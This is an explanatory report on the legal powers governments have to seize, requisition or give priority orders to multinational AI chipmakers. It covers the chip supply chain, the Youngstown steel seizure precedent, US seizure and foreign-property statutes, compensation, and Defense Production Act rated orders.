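# Can governments seize or coerce multinational chipmakers for strategic AI purposes?

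## What governments can demand of a chipmaker, and where AI chips are made

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run advanced AI models. A few companies design them and even fewer manufacture them, and those companies have factories, owners, suppliers and customers in different countries. Governments have several legal ways to make a private company serve a public need, from compulsory orders for goods to seizure. These powers work best when an industry's plants and suppliers are all in the government's own territory. They are poorly suited to chipmaking because no government has authority over every step in making the best chips.

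Suppose a defence ministry wants 100,000 AI accelerators ahead of every commercial customer. Whom can it order, and to do what? The quantity is realistic. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, the US company that supplies Google with its in-house accelerators (TPUs), shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, so the ministry wants less than two weeks' worth. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips into a single data centre. But putting the ministry first would delay orders from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The research institute Epoch AI calculated that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

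Governments have a military and an economic reason to care who gets the chips. The US bars the export to China of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors, among the company's most advanced, because of their potential military use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most ambitious economic argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. They compare the chips to uranium in the nuclear age. Marciniak (2026) makes a more modest claim, which one can accept while doubting that forecast, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. He argues that control over a bottleneck in the supply of AI may give a state or a company power over others that does not come directly from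 military superiority. Chip manufacturing is one of many such bottlenecks. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett, who is interested in how governments might restrain AI, values this concentration because it makes new chips easier to track. It also means that a government that wants to compel production has only a few manufacturers to deal with.

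### The forms of compulsion

A state that wants something from a chipmaker has roughly six options. They are listed here in order of how much choice they leave the company, from least to most.

1. Taking ownership: the state becomes the owner of the company or the plant, which amounts to expropriation if the old owner did not agree.
2. Taking over management: the owner keeps the title, but officials, or an administrator of their choosing, run the company or veto its decisions.
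3. Requisition of output: the state takes finished chips, or the use of a production line, and usually pays compensation.
4. Priority orders and allocation: with a priority order the company must accept the state's order and fill it before its others; with allocation the government decides how all users share a scarce supply.
5. Conditions on subsidies: the company takes public money and in return accepts duties, such as serving the state first in a shortage.
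6. Threats of tariffs or refused licences: the state orders nothing, but makes business costly or impossible for a company that does not go along.

To get its 100,000 chips, the ministry would do better to issue a priority order than to seize a company. The order would move it to the front of the queue, while a seizure would leave it with a factory to run. A foreign owner may also be able to claim compensation for a seizure under an investment treaty. Stronger measures make sense when the company refuses to obey, or when the state wants to decide for years what the plant makes and for whom.

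### From design to server

Which tool a government chooses matters less than whether it has anything within reach to use the tool on. An Nvidia Blackwell processor passes through at least four jurisdictions between design and installation in a data centre.

Nvidia, which is based in California, designs and sells AI processors and writes the software for them, but owns no fabs. Industry estimates put its share of the market for high-end data-centre AI chips at around 80%, according to Koh. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. The second figure is probably lower because it includes accelerators that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres and that don't compete with Nvidia's chips for sales. The largest designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD,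 all of them American, and Huawei of China. US law therefore covers nearly every AI chip designer outside China.

A fab needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors and makes the light sources at its own plant in San Diego. That plant gives the US government some leverage over ASML's EUV machines.

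The wafers come from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). AI accelerators need the advanced processes that the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of these at about 90%. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, though TSMC also makes 4-nanometre chips at a plant in Arizona. Estimates of TSMC's share of the whole foundry market, which includes older processes that make display drivers and power chips, are lower. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, gives TSMC 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6% and SMIC of China at 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% in the second quarter. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC expects 44% for 2026, a lower figure because IDC counts a wider range of chip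 manufacturing in the total.

Each Blackwell is useless for this work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the US company Micron 18%. SK hynix built its lead as a key supplier to Nvidia (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may since have overtaken it. The bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. That estimate comes from regional export statistics, not company accounts, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026). The order hardly matters to a government that wants to compel an HBM maker, since Samsung and SK hynix are both South Korean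 and together take more than four-fifths of the revenue.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC dominates here too, with its CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) process. SemiMedia (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, some 60% of world demand, and would get around 510,000 from TSMC. The overflow goes to specialist packaging companies such as SPIL in Taiwan and Amkor in the US, and Intel, which has plants in the US, is winning business for its own method, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona, which should reach mass production by 2028 if the schedule in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* holds.

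The ministry's order for 100,000 accelerators would take roughly 11,000 wafers, based on the forecast that Nvidia would ship up to 5.4 million chips from those 595,000 wafers, or about nine per wafer. Newer and larger chips would need more wafers, but the order would still be modest compared with TSMC's target of 125,000 wafers a month, which Zeng reported in March 2026.

Which customers would lose out depends on the production step. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big US designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and, by value, over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). The rest of the dies went into phones, computers and other products. So a government short of dies could, in theory, take fab capacity away from phones. If it were short of memory or packaging, it would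 have to take capacity almost entirely from other AI customers.

In the last step, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the accelerators on boards, add cooling and networking, and ship complete server racks from plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the US. This step is the easiest to move and probably the least useful for a government to seize.

China comes closest to having a whole chip supply chain under one government. Huawei designs accelerators, SMIC makes advanced chips, and the memory company CXMT had 10% of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory that goes into HBM, in the second quarter of 2026. Huawei is reportedly bringing forward its next generation of chips, due in 2027, by several months. The Chinese government could give orders to any of these companies. But the Dutch government has not licensed ASML to sell them EUV machines, and the three foreign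 HBM makers hold almost all of the HBM market.

### How far an order reaches

Lawyers distinguish between the power to make a rule and the power to enforce it. A government may write rules about what people do abroad. For example, the US foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. But a government's inspectors, bailiffs and soldiers have no authority in another state unless that state agrees, a principle that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in 1927 in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey. Foreign companies often still obey another country's rules because they have staff, bank accounts or customers there, and that country can fine them, freeze their money or bar them from its market.

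Threatening to cut off US machines or US customers works much better for stopping a foreign fab from doing something than for making it do something. The US government can use such threats to get the fab to turn a buyer away, but it needs the company's consent or the local government's help to get the fab to run an extra shift for the Pentagon. The six forms of compulsion therefore differ greatly in reach. The strong ones require control of the territory where the factory stands. A tariff threat leaves the company free to refuse, but it can reach any company in the world that wants to sell in the market concerned.

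A multinational company makes this harder still because it is legally several companies, often in different countries. TSMC's parent company is Taiwanese, but its Arizona subsidiary is a separate company on US soil, so a US order binds it even if the parent objects. As the owner, the parent can normally replace the subsidiary's directors, but the US government could forbid the new directors to carry out instructions from Taiwan. Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares, but that gives their governments no authority over its fabs. Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. A US order binds the managers in Idaho, while the machines needed to carry it out are under Taiwanese and Japanese law. Chipmakers also depend on foreign suppliers. The engineers who service a lithography machine work for a Dutch company and need Dutch, and sometimes US, permission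 to do so.

| Step | Main companies | Governments that can enforce an order on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | US |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands; Germany and the US for key parts |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Taiwan; US for the Arizona fab |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; Taiwan and Japan for most of Micron's memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor, Intel | mainly Taiwan; US for Intel's plants there |
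| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, US |

A defence ministry's ability to obtain AI chips depends heavily on which country it serves. The US defence department can go to Nvidia, which decides who gets the finished accelerators, so it does not need to intervene at a fab. TSMC and SK hynix can carry on as before without knowing that the buyer has changed. Taiwan's ministry has the fabs and packaging lines within reach, but the chips are Nvidia's designs, made under contract, and the memory is flown in from South Korea. South Korea's ministry could corner the world's supply of HBM and still have no accelerators. Germany's ministry has no accelerator maker it could give orders to, so it would have to buy at the market's pace or use the German-made mirrors in lithography machines as leverage.

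### Three questions for every case

A government's legal authority over a chipmaker depends on the specific asset, which may be its shares, a building, warehouse inventory, design files, or a place in next month's production schedule. A state may have full power over one of these and none over another. The US government's authority over Nvidia's order book is much more useful to it than its authority over TSMC's building in Arizona.

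Any government that controls an input, a market or another of the chipmaker's plants can retaliate, and its response will depend on what the coercing government took. If the US makes Nvidia fill a US department's orders first, foreign customers wait a little longer and their governments complain. If it seizes TSMC's Arizona fab, Taiwan has reason to recall TSMC's engineers and to stop packaging the dies that the fab produces.

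People who think of a fab as a prize tend to give the least attention to what it can deliver without foreign help. The Arizona fab by itself makes only processor dies. To become accelerators, these need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from plants in Asia, and a packaging line, of which the US will have few until about 2028. Even with everything in place, about four months pass between making the die and shipping the chip. Taiwan would do better on its own because it can both make and package the dies, but only for as long as its memory supply lasted and the foreign machines kept running.

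## The 1952 steel seizure and the seizure powers that US law still holds

US presidents took over dozens of private factories during the two world wars. In April 1952 President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills, but he had to return them within two months because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had no legal authority to seize them. The case is still the main precedent on whether a president can seize a business, and it would apply to a chip fab in Arizona.

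The US was then fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon contained steel. When the steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951, Truman sent the dispute over new ones to the Wage Stabilization Board, which oversaw wartime wages. The union put off its strike while the board worked. The board proposed terms in March, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. Truman was unwilling to allow a large rise in steel prices to get the companies to agree. The union called a strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' own presidents to manage them for the government, and the companies could go on paying their bills and dividends.

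### Why Truman used no statute

Truman had three laws to choose from. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government acquire plants only by condemning them in court, a process that the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days, but it gave him no power to seize anything, and Congress had passed it over his veto. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that people also saw it as anti-labour. The union had also already waited 99 days voluntarily.

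Truman's failure to use the Selective Service Act of 1948 is harder to explain. The Act let the President seize any plant that refused or failed to fill a military order, but Truman had placed no such orders with the mills. Justice Tom Clark found no explanation for this in the government's case. He pointed out that the procedure could be quick, since in September 1918 the army served a compulsory order on a metal-stamping company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. Truman may have wanted to act before the furnaces went cold, but the Act applied only after a company had failed to deliver.

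### The ruling and Jackson's three categories

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, the workers walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government relied on the Constitution alone, arguing that the President's powers, including his command of the armed forces, were enough in such an emergency. Black replied that taking private property to keep production going was a job for lawmakers. Congress had considered a power to seize strike-bound plants in 1947 and rejected it, which also counted against Truman. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, arguing that Congress had itself voted the soldiers,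 weapons and money for the war, and that the President could not carry out those programmes without steel. A president who wanted chips for a military AI programme that Congress had funded would probably make the same argument, but *Youngstown* would be a precedent against it.

The justices did not rule out emergency powers altogether. Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not set a procedure for handling it. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do if an invasion were imminent.

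Lawyers and judges today rely mostly on the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. He sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had said about them. These categories would apply, for example, if a president wanted to take over TSMC's fab in Arizona.

1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is then at its greatest. Say the Defense Department orders processor dies under a statute that allows seizure on refusal, TSMC's subsidiary refuses, and the department takes the plant. Courts would give such a seizure every benefit of the doubt. TSMC would have little hope of getting the fab back quickly and would mostly be arguing about money.
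2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". Say Chinese forces land in Taiwan, TSMC's headquarters stops answering, and the president puts officials in charge of the Arizona fab to keep it open. The subsidiary has refused no order, so the statutes on refused orders don't fit. The government would argue that Congress had simply not foreseen the situation. TSMC could reply that Congress has regulated the seizure of factories so closely that it left no gap, which is how Jackson read the laws of 1952. He expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory.
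3. **The action conflicts with the will of Congress.** The president's power is then at "its lowest ebb". Say the president places no order at all, seizes the fab, and gives its output to a private AI company. Congress has tied the seizure of plants to military needs and required an order first. Jackson put Truman's seizure in this category, and this one would very likely join it.

A president can avoid the test by getting the company to agree. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) contrasts Truman's seizure with the shareholdings the Trump administration has acquired, including one in Intel. Some companies may have agreed under pressure, but a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue. The US government now holds stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

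### The requisition power that Congress let go

The seizure power that Truman's lawyers found cumbersome no longer exists. It came from Title II of the Defense Production Act, which covered materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, along with the Act's controls on credit (Levin 2025). The Act's powers over wages, prices and labour disputes had ended two months earlier. Congress kept the milder parts of the Act, which were the priority orders of Title I, financial help for industry, and some general provisions.

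For chips, losing the power to take materials probably matters more than losing the power to take buildings. Under Title II the government could have requisitioned finished accelerators from a warehouse. Today it would normally have to order them and wait for delivery, though its order would be filled before other customers' orders. A company might also cite the lapse as evidence that Congress does not want presidents to requisition property. That argument is weaker than the one from 1947, because Congress let this wartime power expire rather than voting it down.

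### Seizing a plant that refuses military orders

The Selective Service Act provision that Truman left unused is still law (50 U.S.C. 3816). If the President finds that national security requires prompt delivery of an article, he can order it from any company operating a plant that can make it or could readily be converted to make it. The company must give the order whatever precedence the President prescribes. If it doesn't, or if it delivers late, supplies the wrong quality or refuses the price set under the Act, the President may take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to three years in prison.

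The words "or fails" cover even a fab that tries to meet the deadline but misses it because too many of its dies are faulty. The government would not have to prove defiance, whereas it would have under the equivalent laws of 1916 and 1940, which covered only refusal.

But the provision has limits that would matter for AI chips:

- Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions now belong to other agencies. Accelerators for a military data centre could qualify, and perhaps those for nuclear weapons laboratories. A national AI project that served civilian departments or private companies would not.
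- For any order above $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait 60 days, not counting longer recesses. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that a Blackwell processor would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so $25 million buys fewer than 900 of them. A defence ministry that wanted 100,000 would have to wait.
- The order must go to a company that operates a plant, so the government would have to order the dies from TSMC's subsidiary, not from Nvidia.

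During the 60-day waiting period, either house of Congress can block the order by passing its own resolution. That veto is probably void, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. It is less clear whether the waiting period would survive without the veto.

Under a special rule for steel in the same section, the President can require all US steelmakers to set aside an equal percentage of their output for military orders, and can seize the plants of any that refuse. The section has no such rule for chips, so the government would have to proceed fab by fab.

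### Seizing a plant in wartime

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly section 2538) is faster and broader, but it applies only during a war or when one is "imminent". Any department acting for the President may then order "necessary products or materials" from any company that makes them or could do so, with no $25 million threshold or waiting period. The department may seize the plant if the company refuses to give the order precedence, to make the goods as specified or to sell at a reasonable price, but here a failure to deliver is not enough by itself.

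The section does not define "imminent". A president who expected a war over Taiwan could invoke the section before fighting began, and a judge would probably hesitate to reject his assessment of the danger. A separate wartime statute covers factories equipped to make ships or war material for the Navy. According to PocketLaw's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, the President may seize just part of such a factory. That would suit a department that wanted only one of a fab's production lines, though chips would first have to count as war material.

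### Buying the plant by force

Eminent domain is the government's general power to take private property for public use, in peace or war, even if the owner has not refused anything. The government files a case in federal court. Under a 1931 law, it can become the owner at once by filing a declaration and depositing its own estimate of the price, and the court settles the final sum later. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas had no doubt that the government could condemn a factory or even an industry to keep the peace between workers and owners.

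He added that only Congress could authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. For a fab, even the initial deposit would run to billions of dollars. In practice a president would have to ask Congress first, which would give TSMC time to prepare, for instance by calling its Taiwanese engineers home.

### Taking foreign property

TSMC's Arizona fab is more exposed to seizure than an Intel fab nearby, because US law gives the President extra powers over foreign-owned property. The best known is in *Presidential authorities* (50 U.S.C. 1702), part of the law behind most US economic sanctions. Since 2001, it has allowed the President to confiscate foreign property when the US is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The President must determine that the owner is a foreign person, organisation or country that planned, authorised, aided or took part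 in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi state funds held in the US.

This power does not apply to TSMC's Arizona fab today because TSMC has not attacked anyone. That could change if China conquered Taiwan and took control of TSMC while fighting the US. The President could then treat the fab as enemy property and transfer it to an American company.

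Another clause of the same section applies even when there is no fighting. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he may "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents have used this power mainly to freeze and move money. Read literally, the clause might let a president dictate what a Taiwanese-owned fab makes. A court could well object that Congress wrote separate statutes for factory orders, and that this reading would make the limits in those statutes pointless.

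The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gives the President a still wider power in wartime. Its current wording in the U.S. Code allows him to take over the property of "any foreign country or national", including friendly ones. He could also do so in a declared emergency until 1977, when Congress restricted the power to wartime. The US last declared war in 1942, and it is uncertain whether an undeclared war would be enough.

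### What earlier seizures gained

Justice Felix Frankfurter's appendix to *Youngstown* lists seizures from the Civil War onwards. Most of those in the Second World War arose from labour disputes. The most famous was at Montgomery Ward, a retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, rejected the government's orders to deal with a union. In April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government enforced its labour terms for a time but gained no weapons from the seizure.

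The seizure of Remington Rand's plant in Southport, New York, is closer to the case of a chip fab. The plant made parts for the Norden bombsight, one of the most intricate devices of the war. The parts were late and of unacceptable quality, so the Navy took over in November 1943 and had its own people supervise the work. It returned the plant in September 1944, well before the war ended. The Navy may have got what it needed by then, but Frankfurter's list gives no output figures.

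The Navy gained less from seizing the aircraft maker Brewster. In April 1942 it took over the company's plants because of inefficient management and late deliveries, put in a new board, and returned them after a month. Brewster still performed badly after the change in management, and in 1944 the Navy cancelled its contract for fighter planes.

When a government takes a foreign company's subsidiary, some of the knowledge needed to run it may remain abroad. During the First World War, the US official in charge of enemy property seized the American subsidiary of Bayer, the German drug maker, and in December 1918 he auctioned it to Sterling Products, a US company, for $5.3 million. Sterling got an aspirin factory, patents and a valuable trademark, but it struggled to make Bayer's other drugs. In 1923 it agreed to give Bayer half the profits on those drugs in return for rights and technical help.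 TSMC develops its manufacturing processes in Taiwan, so whoever took over its Arizona fab might need a similar deal before long.

Ownership of a seized company can also stay in dispute for decades. In 1942 the US Treasury seized General Aniline & Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film owned by a holding company in neutral Switzerland with ties to the German chemical group IG Farben. The US kept a useful supplier running through the war, but Switzerland sued at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 1959 because the owner still had remedies in US courts. The US government sold the company only in 1965, after agreeing to split the proceeds with the Swiss owner.

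### The price of a seized fab

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. This protection also covers foreigners whose countries are not at war with the US, as the Supreme Court held in 1931 in a case about Russian shipping contracts. Justice Douglas wrote in *Youngstown* that a temporary seizure is also a taking, even if it lasts only a week.

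For a permanent taking, compensation normally means market value, or what a willing buyer would pay. TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on its first three Arizona fabs, an average of over $20 billion each. A fab's market value could be higher than that if customers had booked its capacity for years ahead. It could also be much lower, because a buyer without TSMC's processes and customers would get only the building and its machines.

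The government would owe rent for a temporary seizure. Suppose a fab cost $20 billion, including $15 billion for machines that wear out or become obsolete in five years. The machines lose $3 billion in value a year, and a 10% return on the whole investment adds $2 billion, so a fair rent might be around $5 billion a year. The government would also have to pay the staff and buy chemicals, gases and spare parts.

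The government could owe even more if the fab lost its customers. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building, because the seizure had left the company unable to serve them. Apple or Nvidia would likewise take their orders elsewhere if the government held a fab for three years.

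A company can claim all this only if the seizure was lawful. Black noted in *Youngstown* that earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials took without authority. This was one of his reasons for ruling on the seizure immediately instead of leaving the steel companies to sue for damages. TSMC would therefore have good reason to seek an immediate injunction against a seizure without a statute. The steel case took 55 days from Truman's order to the final ruling. An advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab, so a government that lost as quickly as Truman did would have to return the plant before it finished the first wafers it had started.

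Even after a lawful seizure, the estimated rent on one fab for a year would be more than the $3 billion to $4 billion it would cost to buy 100,000 accelerators at Nvidia's 2024 prices.

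## Priority orders under the US Defense Production Act

The US government can avoid both the rent and the lawsuits by placing orders that chipmakers may not refuse. It can do this under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress kept when it let the requisition power lapse in 1953. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note to military contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or about a thousand a day.

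### How a rated order works

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* section (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the President make a company accept an order and fill it before its others if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He may also allocate materials, services and facilities.

Presidents rarely use these powers themselves. A 2012 executive order divided them among departments by type of goods. The Agriculture Department handles food, for example, and the Energy Department handles energy. The Commerce Department handles everything not assigned to another department, including chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules under which the Defense Department and some other agencies place priority orders for chips.

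An order qualifies for priority if it serves a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* defines national defence broadly enough to include energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Orders for a national AI project run by the Energy Department might therefore qualify, although the law on seizing plants that refuse military orders would not cover them.

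The agency gives each order one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. The Defense Department keeps DX for a short list of its most urgent programmes, such as ballistic missile submarines. Either rating delays other customers' orders only as much as needed to meet the rated order's delivery date, so Nvidia could still supply Microsoft on schedule if it could also meet the Pentagon's date.

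A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it, and may not charge more or set worse terms than for a comparable unrated order. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, according to engine maker GE Aerospace's instructions to its suppliers, *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012). If the company can't meet the delivery date, or if a new DO order would delay a rated order it has already accepted, it must reject the requested date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

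The company may also refuse in a few other situations, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise:

- The buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is another company that makes the item itself.

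Amazon might try the "own use" argument for accelerators it designs for its own data centres, but Nvidia could not, because its business is selling accelerators.

The company must then pass the rating on by placing rated orders with its own suppliers for what it needs to fill the order. Those suppliers must do the same with theirs. A single Pentagon order can therefore require a chemicals company several steps down the chain to supply a chip plant before its other customers.

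The Act's penalties are small. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, at most a third of what Nvidia's chief executive said one Blackwell processor would cost. The threat of up to a year in prison probably matters more to its managers. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and it would need such an order to get the chips.

A company that obeys a priority order has to keep other customers waiting, and they might sue for breach of contract. Section 707 of the Act protects the company from liability for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying. Courts have interpreted this protection broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, and won about $24.5 million at trial. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the protection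 also covered delays caused by military work that the company had prioritized at the government's informal request.

The protection under section 707 has gaps. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two chemical companies that had produced Agent Orange under the Act and then paid to settle veterans' claims. Section 707 gave them a defence in court but no right to reimbursement. A foreign court might not apply section 707. If a customer in Abu Dhabi sued Nvidia under a contract governed by English law, Nvidia would probably have to rely on any terms in the contract about government orders.

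### Controlling the civilian market

The allocation power lets officials control how supply is divided among all buyers, not just put one buyer's order first. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out procedures for this. The Commerce Department can make a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, for instance a fifth of the wafers at TSMC's Arizona fab. It can direct a company to do or stop doing something. It can also cap how much of a product goes to a particular use, such as the number of accelerators for commercial chatbots.

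Congress allows the President to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". These conditions date from the early 1950s, when Congress was winding down Korean War controls.

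The Pentagon's order for 100,000 accelerators would probably fail the second test because ordinary customers would hardly notice the disruption. If the military wanted half of Nvidia's output for a year, the President would have a much better case for deciding how hospitals, banks and AI companies should share the remaining half. A company could argue that a very large priority order itself controls civilian distribution, so the President must make both findings before placing it. The statute doesn't specify how large an order would have to be to count as such control.

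President Donald Trump made the findings for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, has documented that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). A president who allocated AI chips would have few court rulings to rely on.

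### An order for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the Defense Department places a DO order with Nvidia for 100,000 Blackwell processors for a military data centre. Nvidia sells this product and operates in California, so it has to accept. The order equals about a week of Nvidia's 2026 output, as forecast by Morgan Stanley. Nvidia could fill it with processors already leaving the packaging lines in Taiwan, and its other customers would wait roughly a week longer. The order would impose no duty on any company in Taiwan or South Korea.

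The Pentagon would have more difficulty getting 100,000 processors if it wanted them added to Nvidia's normal output rather than diverted from American AI companies. Nvidia would then need extra dies, memory and packaging, and would have to place rated orders for them.

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have to obey the order. It would start Nvidia's wafers before Apple's and pass the rating on to its American suppliers of gases and chemicals. If Nvidia normally buys its wafers from the parent company in Taiwan, the subsidiary might object that it doesn't sell to Nvidia, but the Commerce Department could overrule that objection.

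The legal duty applies only within the United States. GE Aerospace tells its suppliers that the system does not apply to international suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan could treat a rated order for more packaging as a request from a large customer and decline it. Nvidia could still use the packaging capacity it has already booked there, but that would take capacity from its other customers, which the Pentagon wanted to avoid.

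Memory has the same problem. Each Blackwell needs eight stacks of HBM, so the order requires 800,000 stacks. SK hynix and Samsung both have sales subsidiaries in California, and a rated order would bind those subsidiaries, but only for the stock they hold in the US. They cannot make their parent companies in South Korea produce more. Micron's managers in Idaho would have to put the order first, and they could tell their plants in Taiwan and Japan to do the same unless the governments there objected. But Micron has less than a fifth of the HBM market, and most of its output already has buyers.

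Title I is effective at putting the Pentagon's orders ahead of Nvidia's other orders, but it does little to speed up chip supply. Even if every foreign supplier agreed to help, extra chips would take months to make.

### Help from allied governments

The Defense Department has tried to get priority for its orders abroad through security of supply arrangements, which are non-binding agreements with allied defence ministries, including those of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea signed theirs in 2023. Each side promises to help the other get military goods quickly. If the South Korean ministry needs an American part, the Defense Department can support its request for a US priority rating, which American suppliers must obey. South Korean companies can in turn sign a code of conduct promising to make every reasonable effort to put US military orders first.

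The arrangements are lopsided because US law compels US companies to help an ally, whereas the ally's companies mostly just promise to try to help in return. Canada is an exception, because it has its own defence production law and has long coordinated priority orders with the US.

The arrangement with South Korea would give the Pentagon an official channel for asking SK hynix to deliver a batch of memory for its accelerators sooner. SK hynix might well agree, since the request would help Nvidia, its best-known customer. But it would be taking a legal risk, because section 707 would not protect it in a South Korean court if it voluntarily delayed another buyer's memory. As of 2025 the Pentagon had no such arrangement with Taiwan, where the US needed the most help, so its formal claim was weakest there.

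Goodwill also depends on how the US treats its allies' own orders, as Trump's dispute with the American manufacturer 3M showed in April 2020. Respirator masks were scarce, and Trump invoked the Act against the company. His administration wanted 3M to import more masks from its foreign plants and stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly warned that other countries might retaliate, which could leave the US with fewer masks. Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, pointed out that medical workers and supplies crossed the border in both directions. Four days after Trump's order, the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from its plant in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America.

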